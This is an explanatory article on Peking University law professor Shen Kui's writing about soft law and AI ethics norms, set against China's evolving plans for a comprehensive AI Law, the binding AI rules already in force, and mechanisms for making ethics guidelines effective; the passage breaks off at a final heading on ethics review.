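# Shen Kui on soft law and China's plans for a comprehensive AI law

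## Shen Kui and China's legislative plans for AI

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University Law School who works on administrative law, which governs how public authorities act, and on soft law, rules that guide conduct without legal penalties. Shen earned three law degrees at Peking University, the last a doctorate in 1998, and was vice dean of the law school from 2006 to 2014. ChinaFile (2020), an online magazine about China, also lists Shen as president of the Soft Law Society of the China Behavior Law Association and as a member of the national drug regulator's legal counsel committee. Shen's 1999 book *The Balance Theory* develops the idea of Luo Haocai (罗豪才), an administrative lawyer at the same university, that administrative law should balance the powers of officials against the rights of citizens. Luo later founded the Chinese school of soft-law research to which Shen belongs.

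Shen's main work on AI is a 2024 article on how to put AI ethics norms into effect, in which Shen doubts that uniform binding regulation can fit all AI. That doubt bears on a live question in Chinese politics. Since 2023 the government has been considering a single national statute on AI, the AI Law, but it had published no official draft by early November 2026. For now, regulators govern AI mostly through narrower rules of their own. (Shen Kui is a different person from Shen Wei, Shen Weixing and Shen Weiwei, who also write on AI law.)

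### Soft law, hard law and the ranks of Chinese legislation

Soft law consists of rules, principles or guidelines that are meant to guide conduct but carry no legal penalty for breach. Hard law is binding, and the state enforces it. China's technical standards for AI include both. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), mandatory national standards have legal force, while recommended ones do not, although regulators and companies widely use them to judge whether a company is complying with the law. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued in 2024 and updated in September 2025, is also non-binding, but it has influenced later rules and standards.

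Hard law in China is ranked, and a lower-ranking rule must not conflict with a higher one. Statutes (法律) rank just below the constitution, and only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass them. The full Congress meets once a year, so the Standing Committee handles most legislation. The State Council, China's cabinet, makes administrative regulations (行政法规), which rank below statutes. Agency rules (部门规章) rank below both and come from ministries and regulators, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online services.

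The State Council's legislative work plan for 2025, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), shows the difference between a statute and a State Council regulation. It lists 16 bills that the State Council intended to send to the Standing Committee and, separately, 30 regulations that it intended to make or revise on its own authority. The drafting body named for each entry consults the other departments concerned and sends its text to the Ministry of Justice, which reviews it and can return it for more work. The ministry can organise the drafting itself for urgent projects that matter greatly to the Party leadership. A bill for a statute must then still go through the Standing Committee.

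### The AI Law on the work plans

The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish an annual legislative work plan, in which a bill's category matters as much as its title. The State Council separates bills it intends to submit (拟提请) from bills it is preparing to submit (预备提请). The Standing Committee separates bills under review, or due for a first review, from "preparatory projects" (预备审议项目), which still need research and drafting. It will take these up as circumstances allow.

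The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for the year on 6 June 2023. The annex to the plan, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists a "draft AI Law" (人工智能法草案) as one of 34 bills in preparation. It names a drafter for each of the 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit, but not for the draft AI Law or any other bill in preparation.

The Standing Committee did not make the same commitment. Its plan for the five years to 2028, released in September 2023, lists 130 projects, including a Digital Economy Promotion Law but not an AI Law. The plan mentions AI only in a general clause that allows the Standing Committee to schedule legislation needed to advance, among other things, "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展). The omission did not rule out an AI Law. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the Chinese legislature,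 notes that these five-year plans are guidelines and that the Standing Committee can adjust its agenda through yearly plans.

In 2024 the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council released their legislative plans a day apart, but the wording still differed. The Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), came out on 8 May, as NPC Observer (2024) reported. Its preparatory projects include legislation on "internet governance and the healthy development of AI" (网络治理和人工智能健康发展), which is a subject area rather than a named bill. The State Council again included a "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" among the bills it was preparing to submit, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

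Two months later an official explained how the legislature was approaching the subject. Wang Hongyu directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, the body that does much of the Standing Committee's legal work. At a conference in Beijing on 11 July 2024, Wang described a phased approach:

- apply existing law flexibly, through legal or judicial interpretation, to problems such as the use of copyrighted works in training large models;
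- leave particular applications to local or State Council legislation, as China has done with connected vehicles;
- deal with urgent problems through short, targeted laws or amendments to existing ones.

Wang said a general AI law should deal with the legal questions common to the whole field. Wang also warned against exaggerating the risks of AI and said that failing to develop was itself the greatest insecurity. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI Law for at least two to three years and that companies would meanwhile see more soft-law guidelines, norms and principles. The timing forecast has held so far, but the soft-law forecast was only partly right because regulators have since added several binding rules.

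The State Council's 2025 plan no longer names an AI bill, either among the 16 bills that it intended to submit or among the 25 that it was preparing. The State Council promised only to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作), in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The legislature's position hardly changed. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) again lists the healthy development of AI as a preparatory project, this time next to legislation against illegal conduct online.

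The two phrases are different commitments. A "draft AI Law" is a particular statute that the State Council would have to submit to the Standing Committee, even if nobody has set a date. "Legislative work" on AI could lead to a statute, but also to an amendment to an existing law, several narrower laws or a State Council regulation. The 2025 plan contains a similarly open promise to advance legislation on overseas investment, and a year later that project reappeared as a State Council regulation, which ranks one level below a statute. AI legislation may not go the same way, but the wording leaves the possibility open.

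### The 2026 plans and later statements

Both bodies released their 2026 plans on 11 May 2026. The State Council's language became stronger. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an interview article from July, quotes its promise to "accelerate" (加快推进) "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展综合性立法). The 2025 plan had used neither "accelerate" nor "comprehensive" for AI legislation. The State Council also promised faster work on laws for common elements of AI systems, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on laws for important applications. It evidently expects narrower legislation to continue alongside comprehensive legislation.

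The project lists give less reason to expect a bill soon. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates them in full. They contain 14 bills to submit, 28 more in preparation and 24 regulations to make or revise, none of which is an AI law or regulation by name. The promise of comprehensive legislation appears only in the text before the lists, so no ministry has public responsibility for a draft and there is no indication of when one would reach the legislature.

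The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) again lists "the healthy development of AI" (人工智能健康发展) under preparatory projects, for the third year running. The Standing Committee asks those responsible to press on with research and drafting (抓紧开展调研和起草工作). The same instruction appears in the 2024 and 2025 plans and covers every project in the category, so it does not by itself indicate a new push.

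A law's preparatory status gives little indication of how quickly it will pass. The National Development Planning Law was a preparatory project in 2024, was due for a first review in 2025 and had passed by the time the 2026 plan came out. The Telecommunications Law has remained a preparatory project in all three years.

Officials have gone further in speeches than in the plans. In its work report of 9 March 2026, the Standing Committee promised more research on AI legislation, the Global Times (2026) reported. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, later spoke of speeding up research on a comprehensive law, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, made the most direct statement. On 31 July its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said that it would "speed up the legislative process for the AI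 Law" (加快人工智能法的立法进程), according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Jiang used the name "AI Law", which the State Council had dropped from its plan in 2025.

The commission returned to broader language at a press conference on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive AI legislation" (人工智能基础性综合性立法), which would be the main support for a wider system of AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The government therefore appears to want both a comprehensive law and more soft-law guidance. Caixin's report, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

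These statements show that the commission wants a law, but it does not control the legislature's calendar. On 4 November the Standing Committee's Council of Chairpersons, which decides what goes before the full committee, went through the drafts for the committee's next session. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议 听取有关草案和议案审议情况汇报 赵乐际主持* (2026) lists bills on Antarctica, water, cross-border corruption and public-interest litigation, among others. The only AI item was a decision to ratify the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization. Scholars have written their own draft AI laws, which have no legal force, and they disagree about when China should pass one.

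### The rules already in force

China already regulates AI without an AI Law. Three statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information apply to AI systems whenever those subjects are involved. In 2025 the legislature also added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. It requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and safety supervision. The article does not set out detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500 points out, but it gives later rules a basis in statute.

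The detailed duties come from ministries and regulators. The main measures are:

| Subject | In force since | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Online services must let users opt out of personalised recommendations. Services that can influence public opinion must also file with the regulator and undergo security assessments. |
| Deep synthesis, including deepfakes | January 2023 | Service providers must verify users' identities, manage content and mark synthetic material. |
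| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers serving the public in China must use lawful training data, protect personal information and handle complaints. Research systems closed to the public are exempt. |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry visible labels and identifiers in its metadata. Platforms that distribute it must check the identifiers. |
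| AI ethics review (trial measures) | March 2026 | Organisations must set up internal ethics committees. Some high-risk work also needs review by outside experts. |
| Human-like AI services, such as companions | July 2026 | Providers must disclose that users are dealing with AI, guard against emotional dependence and protect minors. |

The Cyberspace Administration led the work on most of these measures and has started to enforce them more actively. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including services that had not filed and content without labels. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. Regulators are also consulting on rules for digital virtual humans.

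Some Chinese lawyers think parts of this system now belong in higher-ranking law. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences praised the agency rules for dealing quickly with new problems. But he proposed moving the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-ranking law when the time is right, to give them more authority and make them more effective. An AI Law could do this, but so could an amendment or a State Council regulation.

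The ethics review measures are the closest to Shen's subject, soft law. According to Legal 500, before the measures took effect, China's AI ethics guidelines were soft law, with no means of enforcement and no institution accountable for applying them.

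## Why Shen would not rely on binding law alone

Shen's main article on AI, *论软法的实施机制* (2024) ("On the mechanisms for implementing soft law"), is about the weak effect of ethics guidelines. It does not discuss the proposed AI Law, although it was published after the law had appeared on the State Council's plan. Web and news searches in Chinese and English also found no interview, lecture or essay in which Shen supports or opposes such a law, but the searches were too few to rule one out. Shen is not among the eight contributors to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a journal symposium on whether an AI Law is necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote in it that speeding up AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view. Any position on the AI Law attributed to Shen is therefore an inference from Shen's general writing on soft and hard law.

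### Validity and effect

Shen distinguishes a rule's validity (效力), meaning that people ought to follow it, from its effect (实效), meaning that they do. The validity of soft law rests on persuasion. Shen treats a soft-law rule as valid if it does not conflict with hard law or its principles and spirit, and if it broadly matches what the community concerned regards as a better public good. Its persuasive force depends on the authority of the body that wrote it, how widely people accept the good it serves, and how much consultation went into it.

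A valid rule can therefore have no effect. Shen expects this to be common at first, because most soft law asks people to change what they do and bear the burden of doing so. Unlike obeying a statute, following a voluntary guideline doesn't spare a company a fine, and the company may lose ground to rivals that ignore the guideline. Shen also thinks that a rule with neither legal force nor practical effect can hardly be called soft law, so publishing a list of principles is only a first step.

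The boundary between soft and hard law is not always clear. In an earlier article, *自治、国家强制与软法* (2023), Shen argues that state coercion can be indirect and held in reserve. Many organisations make their own rules under powers granted by higher law, and the state ultimately backs those rules with coercion. Shen concludes that some rules are neither soft nor hard law. An industry association's AI code would not count as soft law merely because the association wrote it.

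### The effectiveness deficit

Shen uses the term "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) for the gap between the effort put into AI ethics norms and their small effect on conduct. Shen's evidence for this gap comes mainly from three studies by other researchers, none of which measured conduct in China.

In a 2019 study, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents containing AI ethics norms from around the world. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Even where documents used the same word, they differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. This disagreement makes the norms harder to follow, but it does not show that companies ignored them. Shen reports that the researchers left open whether companies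 followed them.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich, looked more directly at enforcement. In 2019 it found that industry had led the writing of most of the 83 guidelines it had collected, and that few came with any oversight. By April 2020 its inventory held more than 160 guidelines, but only ten had enforcement mechanisms. It also criticised the guidelines of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. Facebook, Google and Twitter had not adopted them, although many of their engineers were IEEE members.

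Gary Marchant, an American law professor on whose work Shen relies, reported somewhat better results from a larger count in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that their promises were kept. About a third therefore had some mechanism, compared with roughly 6% in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. The two counts probably used different tests, since a public progress report might satisfy Marchant's but would not amount to enforcement. Both also measure what the documents provide for, not whether companies follow them, which companies may do even without enforcement.

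The third piece of research is an experiment on individual decisions. Researchers at North Carolina State University gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven multiple-choice questions, each about a short scenario involving an ethical decision. They told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and did not show the code to a control group. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, either among the students or among the professionals.

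Shen takes this as confirmation of the effectiveness deficit, but the experiment is too limited to confirm it. The participants faced hypothetical choices, without the deadlines, managers and customers that shape real ones. Some may already have agreed with the code before reading it, and a test with 168 people can miss a small effect. Participants also only read the code once, which is very different from working in a company that trains its staff in the code and checks their work against it. Finally, the code covers computing in general, though Shen connects it to AI by pointing out that technical experts write most AI ethics norms too, and that these norms also rely on good design.

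Most of this evidence is also old. About 90% of the programmes in Marchant's database date from 2017 to 2019, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, and all three of Shen's main sources predate ChatGPT. Shen identifies only three Chinese documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory and adds later Chinese norms, including a 2021 code from a national expert committee on AI governance, but gives no data on whether Chinese companies follow them. Chinese companies may have more reason to follow such norms than Western companies do, because Chinese regulators already use some non-binding standards to judge whether companies comply with the law. The evidence shows that guidelines often lack enforcement, but the size of this deficit in China is unknown.

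### Google's principles and other signs of effect

Shen disputes the claim that AI ethics norms have almost no effect. Shen's main corporate example is Google, which published its AI Principles in 2018 and then reported every year on how it was applying them. Shen argues that such principles bind the companies that issue them "more or less" (或多或少), and that Google exposed itself to criticism by reporting publicly. But Shen concedes that nobody had neutrally and fully assessed whether the reports were accurate or how far Google had followed its principles.

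The best-known test of the principles was Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but Shen notes that observers credited employee protests rather than the principles. Google had also defended the work, saying that the technology only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. This implied that the project did not breach its pledge to avoid AI for weapons. In February 2025 Google removed that pledge from its principles.

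The removal considerably weakens Shen's example. Google needed no one's permission to write the rule, decide what it covered and then withdraw it, which a company cannot do with a statute. The public pledge may still have given employees a standard to appeal to while it lasted, so the example is better evidence that a pledge can put pressure on a company than that it can bind one.

Shen has stronger evidence from narrower technical work, or "micro-ethics" (微观伦理). A team led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru proposed standard datasheets recording what a training dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what they intended it for. Developers can use them to judge whether a dataset suits their purpose and to avoid some kinds of discrimination. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying the datasheets internally, which is a small change in what developers do. Shen sees similar progress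 in techniques for protecting privacy.

Shen also points to a "promotion effect" (推介实效). Few AI ethics norms existed in 2016, but governments, companies and associations have since published many, which suggests a growing moral consensus. Corporate social responsibility took decades to become more than public relations, and AI ethics might develop in the same way. Shen does not count this consensus as compliance.

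### Seven causes of the deficit

Shen lists seven reasons why AI ethics norms have so little effect. The reasons concern the norms themselves, the incentives of those who should follow them, and the wider society.

| Where the problem lies | Causes |
|---|---|
| The norms | They carry no means of enforcement. They are abstract and rarely reach technical detail. Many bodies issue overlapping norms and use the same terms differently. |
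| Incentives | Profit and speed outweigh ethical concerns. Some ethical designs depend on data that developers collected in unethical ways. |
| Society | Industry, business and science pursue their own goals, and ethical appeals from outside have little influence on them. Governments and companies treat the advance of AI as inevitable. |

Shen calls the problem with data the compliance paradox (合规悖论). Developers have built techniques that protect privacy, but those techniques depend on advances in AI that came from huge amounts of personal data, gathered intrusively through social media, phone apps and connected devices. Shen thinks it very likely that developers often break ethical principles first and consider compliance later, but admits that there is not enough research to say how common this is.

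On the influence of society, Shen draws on the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who borrowed the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. Beck was writing about modern society in general, but Shen applies the comparison to a world in which countries have joined an AI race and official documents describe AI as a historic force to which people must adapt.

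Shen calls two of the seven causes of soft law's failure fundamental: the lack of enforcement and the belief that AI's advance is inevitable. A statute could fix the lack of enforcement by supplying penalties. It could also replace vague principles with definite duties, or give one body the task of reconciling conflicting norms. But the belief in inevitability could weaken hard law as well, because legislators who hold it may write a weak statute and regulators who hold it may enforce the statute weakly.

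### Why soft law is still needed

Shen gives five reasons for keeping soft law despite its poor record. The most familiar is speed. The pacing problem (配速问题) is the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. Following Marchant, Shen divides it into two parts: many legal frameworks rest on the assumption that society and technology stay much the same, and legal institutions are becoming slower to adapt. Soft law can provide guidance on a new concern quickly because it has no strict procedure and many different actors can write it. Marchant's essay for the Carnegie Council gives nanotechnology as an example. In 2021, the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology, 15 years after some experts had insisted that only hard law could govern it.

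China's record supports this argument for statutes more than for other binding rules. The AI Law still has no official draft, but the agency rules on generative AI took effect less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Southern People Weekly, 2026), Yao Xu argues for legislating in much the same way, by "moving fast in small steps". Hard law can keep up better if lawmakers make it in small pieces and revise it often.

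Courts can also apply old statutes to new technology. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on disputes involving AI. Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* that the court adapted existing law rather than creating a separate system for AI. Fault remains the basis of liability unless a law provides otherwise, while product liability covers physical products such as self-driving cars. The opinion came slowly, almost four years after ChatGPT, but it shows that the lack of an AI Law leaves a smaller gap than the pacing problem might suggest.

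Shen also argues that soft law allows cooperative experiment. Nobody yet knows which detailed norms suit each use of AI, so engineers, lawyers, companies and governments need to try different solutions and learn from one another. An IEEE initiative, for example, identified 120 key issues and offered recommendations that companies could choose from. Shen's claim that hard law cannot achieve this goes too far, because a statute can authorise supervised trials with relaxed rules, known as regulatory sandboxes. Zhi Zhenfeng recommended them for Chinese AI legislation in the Legal Daily interview.

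Soft law can also create social pressure. If a norm is widely accepted, a company that rejects it must justify itself to customers, employees and critics. Shen thinks this pressure becomes binding in practice when it outweighs the gains from ignoring the norm. Marchant, however, points out that guidelines work best when companies benefit from following them, and some AI guidelines would cut profits, for example by asking companies not to manipulate people. Social pressure is likely to be weakest in those cases, where companies have the most to gain from ignoring the norm.

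Finally, soft law can cross borders, as AI services and the concerns they raise do. A binding rule normally applies only within a state's jurisdiction or a regional body's territory. Shen recognises that EU law influences other countries (the "Brussels effect") but considers this influence indirect. Other countries do not usually copy EU rules outright, and the rules bind only companies that want to enter the EU market. International norms could reach further, although Shen concedes that they have not yet had the effect people hoped for. This potential reach is a good reason to keep international soft law, but it is not an argument against a Chinese statute for matters within China.

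### Uniform regulation and an AI Law

The reason most clearly relevant to an AI Law is that soft law can fit different technologies. "Artificial intelligence" is an abstract label for many techniques, and Shen's examples show how much their problems can differ. An algorithm in Arkansas sharply cut the care available to some patients with diabetes or cerebral palsy. YouTube's recommendation system, built to increase viewing time, helped spread conspiracy theories. Google searches for names historically associated with Black people brought up suggestions of a criminal record.

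Ethical demands can conflict even for a single technology, such as facial recognition. Critics complained that these systems recognised people of colour poorly, and Microsoft publicised its work to improve them. Other critics replied that better recognition could make things worse for Black communities, which had long been targets of surveillance. A law requiring systems to recognise all faces equally well would address the first complaint but not the second.

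From such cases Shen concludes that "comprehensive, uniform regulation based on hard law" (全面的、以硬法为基础的统一监管) will very likely be hard to fit to diverse technologies and ethical demands. Shen adds that regulation sometimes hurts small businesses by creating barriers that only large ones can overcome. Companies, industry bodies and other groups can instead write guidance for particular problems.

Shen argues against relying on hard law alone, specifically against a single set of binding requirements for all AI. A statute could instead divide responsibilities among regulators, set minimum duties and leave the detail to agency rules and standards. Shen notes the growing number of binding AI rules, including China's rules on algorithms and generative AI, and says only that they cannot completely replace soft law. Shen also cites the EU's AI Act, whose preamble encourages companies and others to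 draw on the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines when they write voluntary standards. Shen concludes by describing soft law as working together with hard law.

Other Chinese scholars of soft law take a similar position. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, argue that hard law is too rigid to govern AI by itself, but that soft law lacks authority and needs the support of a sound system of hard law. *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026) also recommends combining the two.

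Concern about fit is also common among scholars who accept that China will legislate. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), who discusses how to design the legislation in *中國人工智能立法*, warns against treating AI as one uniform object because its stages of development, capabilities and uses differ. In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi prefers laws for particular fields for now, since a comprehensive law might try to cover everything and end up as empty principles, but he expects a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Shen's own law school, wants legislation to focus on a framework that identifies the values at stake and settles who decides what and by which procedures. Such a framework would largely avoid Shen's objection.

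Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, argues that existing provisions, scattered across different laws, leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang therefore proposes a single AI law built around trust, but with requirements graded and adapted to particular uses. Shen makes much the same complaint about overlapping ethics norms but does not consider whether scattered hard law has the same fault. If it does, a statute that coordinates the existing rules could be useful even on Shen's view of uniform regulation.

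Shen's point about small firms has less support. Shen gives it one sentence, citing an American law journal article, Marchant and Gutierrez's *Soft Law 2.0* (2023), and provides no figures for Chinese companies. Wang notes that critics have made the same complaint about the EU's AI Act. But lawmakers and courts can reduce the burden. The Supreme People's Court's opinion allows courts to find developers not liable for harm if they share code modules free as open source and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, welcomed this provision, arguing that strict liability for everyone would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies. A draft AI law from Zhejiang University is also meant to reduce duplicate compliance work and the load on smaller firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界*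 (2026). Soft law can burden small firms too, since a company without a legal department may struggle to work out which of many overlapping guidelines to follow.

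## How Shen would make soft law work, and what binding rules add

To remedy the effectiveness deficit, Shen would change what a company gains or loses by following an ethics norm. Shen cites Miriam Hartlapp, a professor in Berlin who studied how EU soft law worked in the member states and found that a rule's legitimacy mattered less than whether people benefited from following it. Shen identifies six mechanisms that could benefit companies that follow a norm or disadvantage those that ignore it: organisations, pressure, incentives, engineering methods, benchmarks and interaction with hard law.

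An invented example (not Shen's) illustrates all six. A Chinese hospital wants to buy software that checks chest scans for lung cancer. In its published ethics principles, the developer promises fairness, transparency and human control. The software needs approval as a medical device, but approval alone does not make the developer keep those promises.

### Organisations and pressure

Someone has to write ethics norms, update them, persuade companies to sign up and check whether those companies keep their word. Governments, companies, industry associations, independent groups and research teams can all do this work. In the hospital example, the developer's ethics committee might examine the software before the developer sells it, and the hospital's committee might examine it before the hospital buys it.

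Shen thinks governments may neglect ethics for the sake of industrial growth, and companies may set up ethics teams mainly for their reputation. In Shen's account, in 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, who led an AI ethics team there, over a paper criticising large language models, and several senior colleagues then left. Shen has more confidence in independent monitors, such as the AI Now Institute in the United States, and in researchers who build ethics into technical work.

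Chinese companies' ethics committees are hard to judge from outside. Alibaba, Tencent and the facial-recognition company Megvii all have one, but Zeng, Liang and Zhang found no published review cases or transparency reports from them.

Pressure can come from the press, from staff or from overseers. Bad publicity can cost a company sales, but only if debate is open, consumers care about ethics and a better product is available to them. Patients, for example, rarely know which software analysed their scan, let alone get to choose it. Pressure on the developer would more likely come from a radiologist who noticed that the software missed more tumours in women and told the hospital or a journalist.

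Shen's examples of staff pressure are all American. In 2019 Google dissolved its AI ethics council little more than a week after creating it, because thousands of employees had protested about some of its members. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI, and won an agreement on its use. Neither case simply shows staff enforcing an ethics norm. The Google employees brought down a body that was supposed to advise on ethics, while the writers were protecting their livelihoods, and their agreement was a binding contract.

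For oversight, Shen turns to a 2015 proposal by Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach for a committee to coordinate AI governance. The committee, which was never set up, would have looked for gaps and overlaps between programmes, warned of new problems and scored each programme's progress.

Pressure from the press and from employees cannot easily work in China. Shen concedes that press pressure needs open debate and that employee pressure depends on how much room institutions give staff to challenge a company, but does not discuss whether China meets these conditions. The state censors the media, and workers cannot form unions outside the official federation. Public criticism still occurs, and Shen mentions the alarm in 2024 over whether Baidu's driverless taxis would take drivers' jobs. But the authorities can restrict such a debate, and employees who organise a protest have little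 protection.

State-run mechanisms, such as public purchasing and official ethics review, may therefore matter more in China than in Shen's American examples, though this is an inference from Shen's conditions. If governments do neglect ethics to promote industry, as Shen fears, this creates a further difficulty, because the main enforcer would also be the industry's main promoter.

### Incentives

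Shen lists six kinds of incentive.

| Incentive | Who acts | What might happen in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | An independent certifier | The developer earns a certificate for following a particular set of norms. |
| Ratings | A university or non-profit | Researchers compare diagnostic products and name the best. |
| Purchasing | Buyers, especially public ones | The hospital considers only certified software. |
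| Cooperation | Developers and users | Several developers and hospitals share ways of finding errors. |
| Funding and publication | Investors, grant-makers and journals | A journal asks for proof of compliance before publishing the developer's results. |
| Lighter supervision | Regulators | Officials inspect a developer with a good compliance system less often. |

Shen thinks purchasing is the most direct of these, because a certificate or an award improves a company's reputation but does not by itself bring in money. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) adds insurers to the list, since they could require companies to have a programme for managing AI risks before providing liability cover, as some did for nanotechnology.

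A certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a certifier that relies on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Zeng, Liang and Zhang also suggest letting suppliers declare their own compliance, which would be cheaper but would give the hospital little assurance. A hospital with a tight budget may buy the cheapest approved product anyway.

Lighter supervision is one of the incentives, but it depends on hard law because a regulator can only relax duties and inspections that already exist. It could also reward the wrong thing, since a developer with excellent paperwork might face fewer inspections while its software became less accurate on scans from newer machines.

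### Engineering methods and benchmarks

Developers also need ways to turn principles into design decisions. Besides Gebru's datasheets, Shen cites ECCOLA, a method from a team led by Ville Vakkuri at the University of Vaasa in Finland. It fits into the short cycles many software teams already work in, so developers consider ethical questions throughout a project.

In the hospital example, a datasheet would tell the buyer which patients and scanners the training images came from. ECCOLA might prompt the developer to ask early how a doctor could overrule the software. But neither method settles what to do when fixing a problem would delay the product. Shen says ECCOLA's makers have improved it over years of use, but gives no evidence that it has led to more ethical products.

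Benchmarks make a general principle specific to one use. Shen's example is a study of assistive robots by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Yasuhisa Hirata of Tohoku University in Japan. They argued that robots raise different ethical concerns depending on whether they help with bathing, walking, using the toilet or another kind of care. Shen acknowledges that they were not trying to write benchmarks, but thinks their distinctions could serve the same purpose.

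A benchmark for the cancer software might set the maximum share of tumours it may miss for each sex and age group, and require a doctor to confirm every result. The developer would know what to aim for and the hospital would know what to test. But someone must write a benchmark for every use and keep revising it. Large companies may also have too much influence over the benchmarks. Zeng, Liang and Zhang report that Chinese standards bodies usually discuss drafts within their own industry circles before asking for public comment, which leaves small companies with little say.

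### Hardening and public promises

Shen's sixth mechanism connects soft law to hard law. Lawmakers may write a soft-law norm into binding law, which is known as hardening, or officials and courts may use the norm when they apply existing law. A company that expects a norm to harden has a reason to follow it early.

Shen takes this idea partly from Andreas Zimmermann, an international law professor at the University of Potsdam. Zimmermann found that non-binding agreements between states can set out terms that later enter a treaty, and that international courts use such agreements to interpret treaties. Shen accepts that an ethics norm used in this way is no longer purely soft law. The mechanism may be the strongest of the six, but some of its success is due to hard law.

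Shen's main example of hardening in AI appears to be wrong. The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 principles from a 2017 meeting that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, convened in California. Shen writes that California has put them into state legislation, but cites a source only for the principles themselves. Shen probably means the California Legislature's resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). In it, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values for AI development and policy, but places no duty on any company.

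Resolutions in California do not have the force of law and do not go to the governor for approval, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, a column on Californian politics. Legislators later considered a nearly identical resolution, which again only expressed support, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Asilomar principles therefore gained official approval without becoming binding, which is an example of what Shen calls the promotion effect.

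A later and better example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and manage serious risks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing such frameworks voluntarily since 2023. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those protections make it safer for staff to pressure their employers, which is another of Shen's mechanisms.

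Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise legal consequences even if lawmakers never write the underlying norm into law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The section doesn't require companies to publish ethics principles, but Shen argues that if a company publishes them and then breaks them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deceptive.

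The FTC's record gives this argument some support. Sayyed's (2026) comments to the commission list its actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Those cases concerned false claims about how well AI products worked, which are easier to test than a promise to respect human dignity. The FTC has come closer to ethics by warning companies that sell access to AI models to keep their privacy promises, though this was not an enforcement action (MediaPost, *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*).

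This kind of enforcement could also encourage companies to promise less. A company can make its principles vaguer or withdraw them, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

More simply, the hospital can copy the developer's promises into the purchase contract. If the contract requires the software to work equally well for men and women, the hospital can seek a remedy when it does not. Chinese law also prohibits false advertising, so regulators might be able to act much as the FTC does, although Shen discusses only the American case.

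### From ethics principles to ethics review in China

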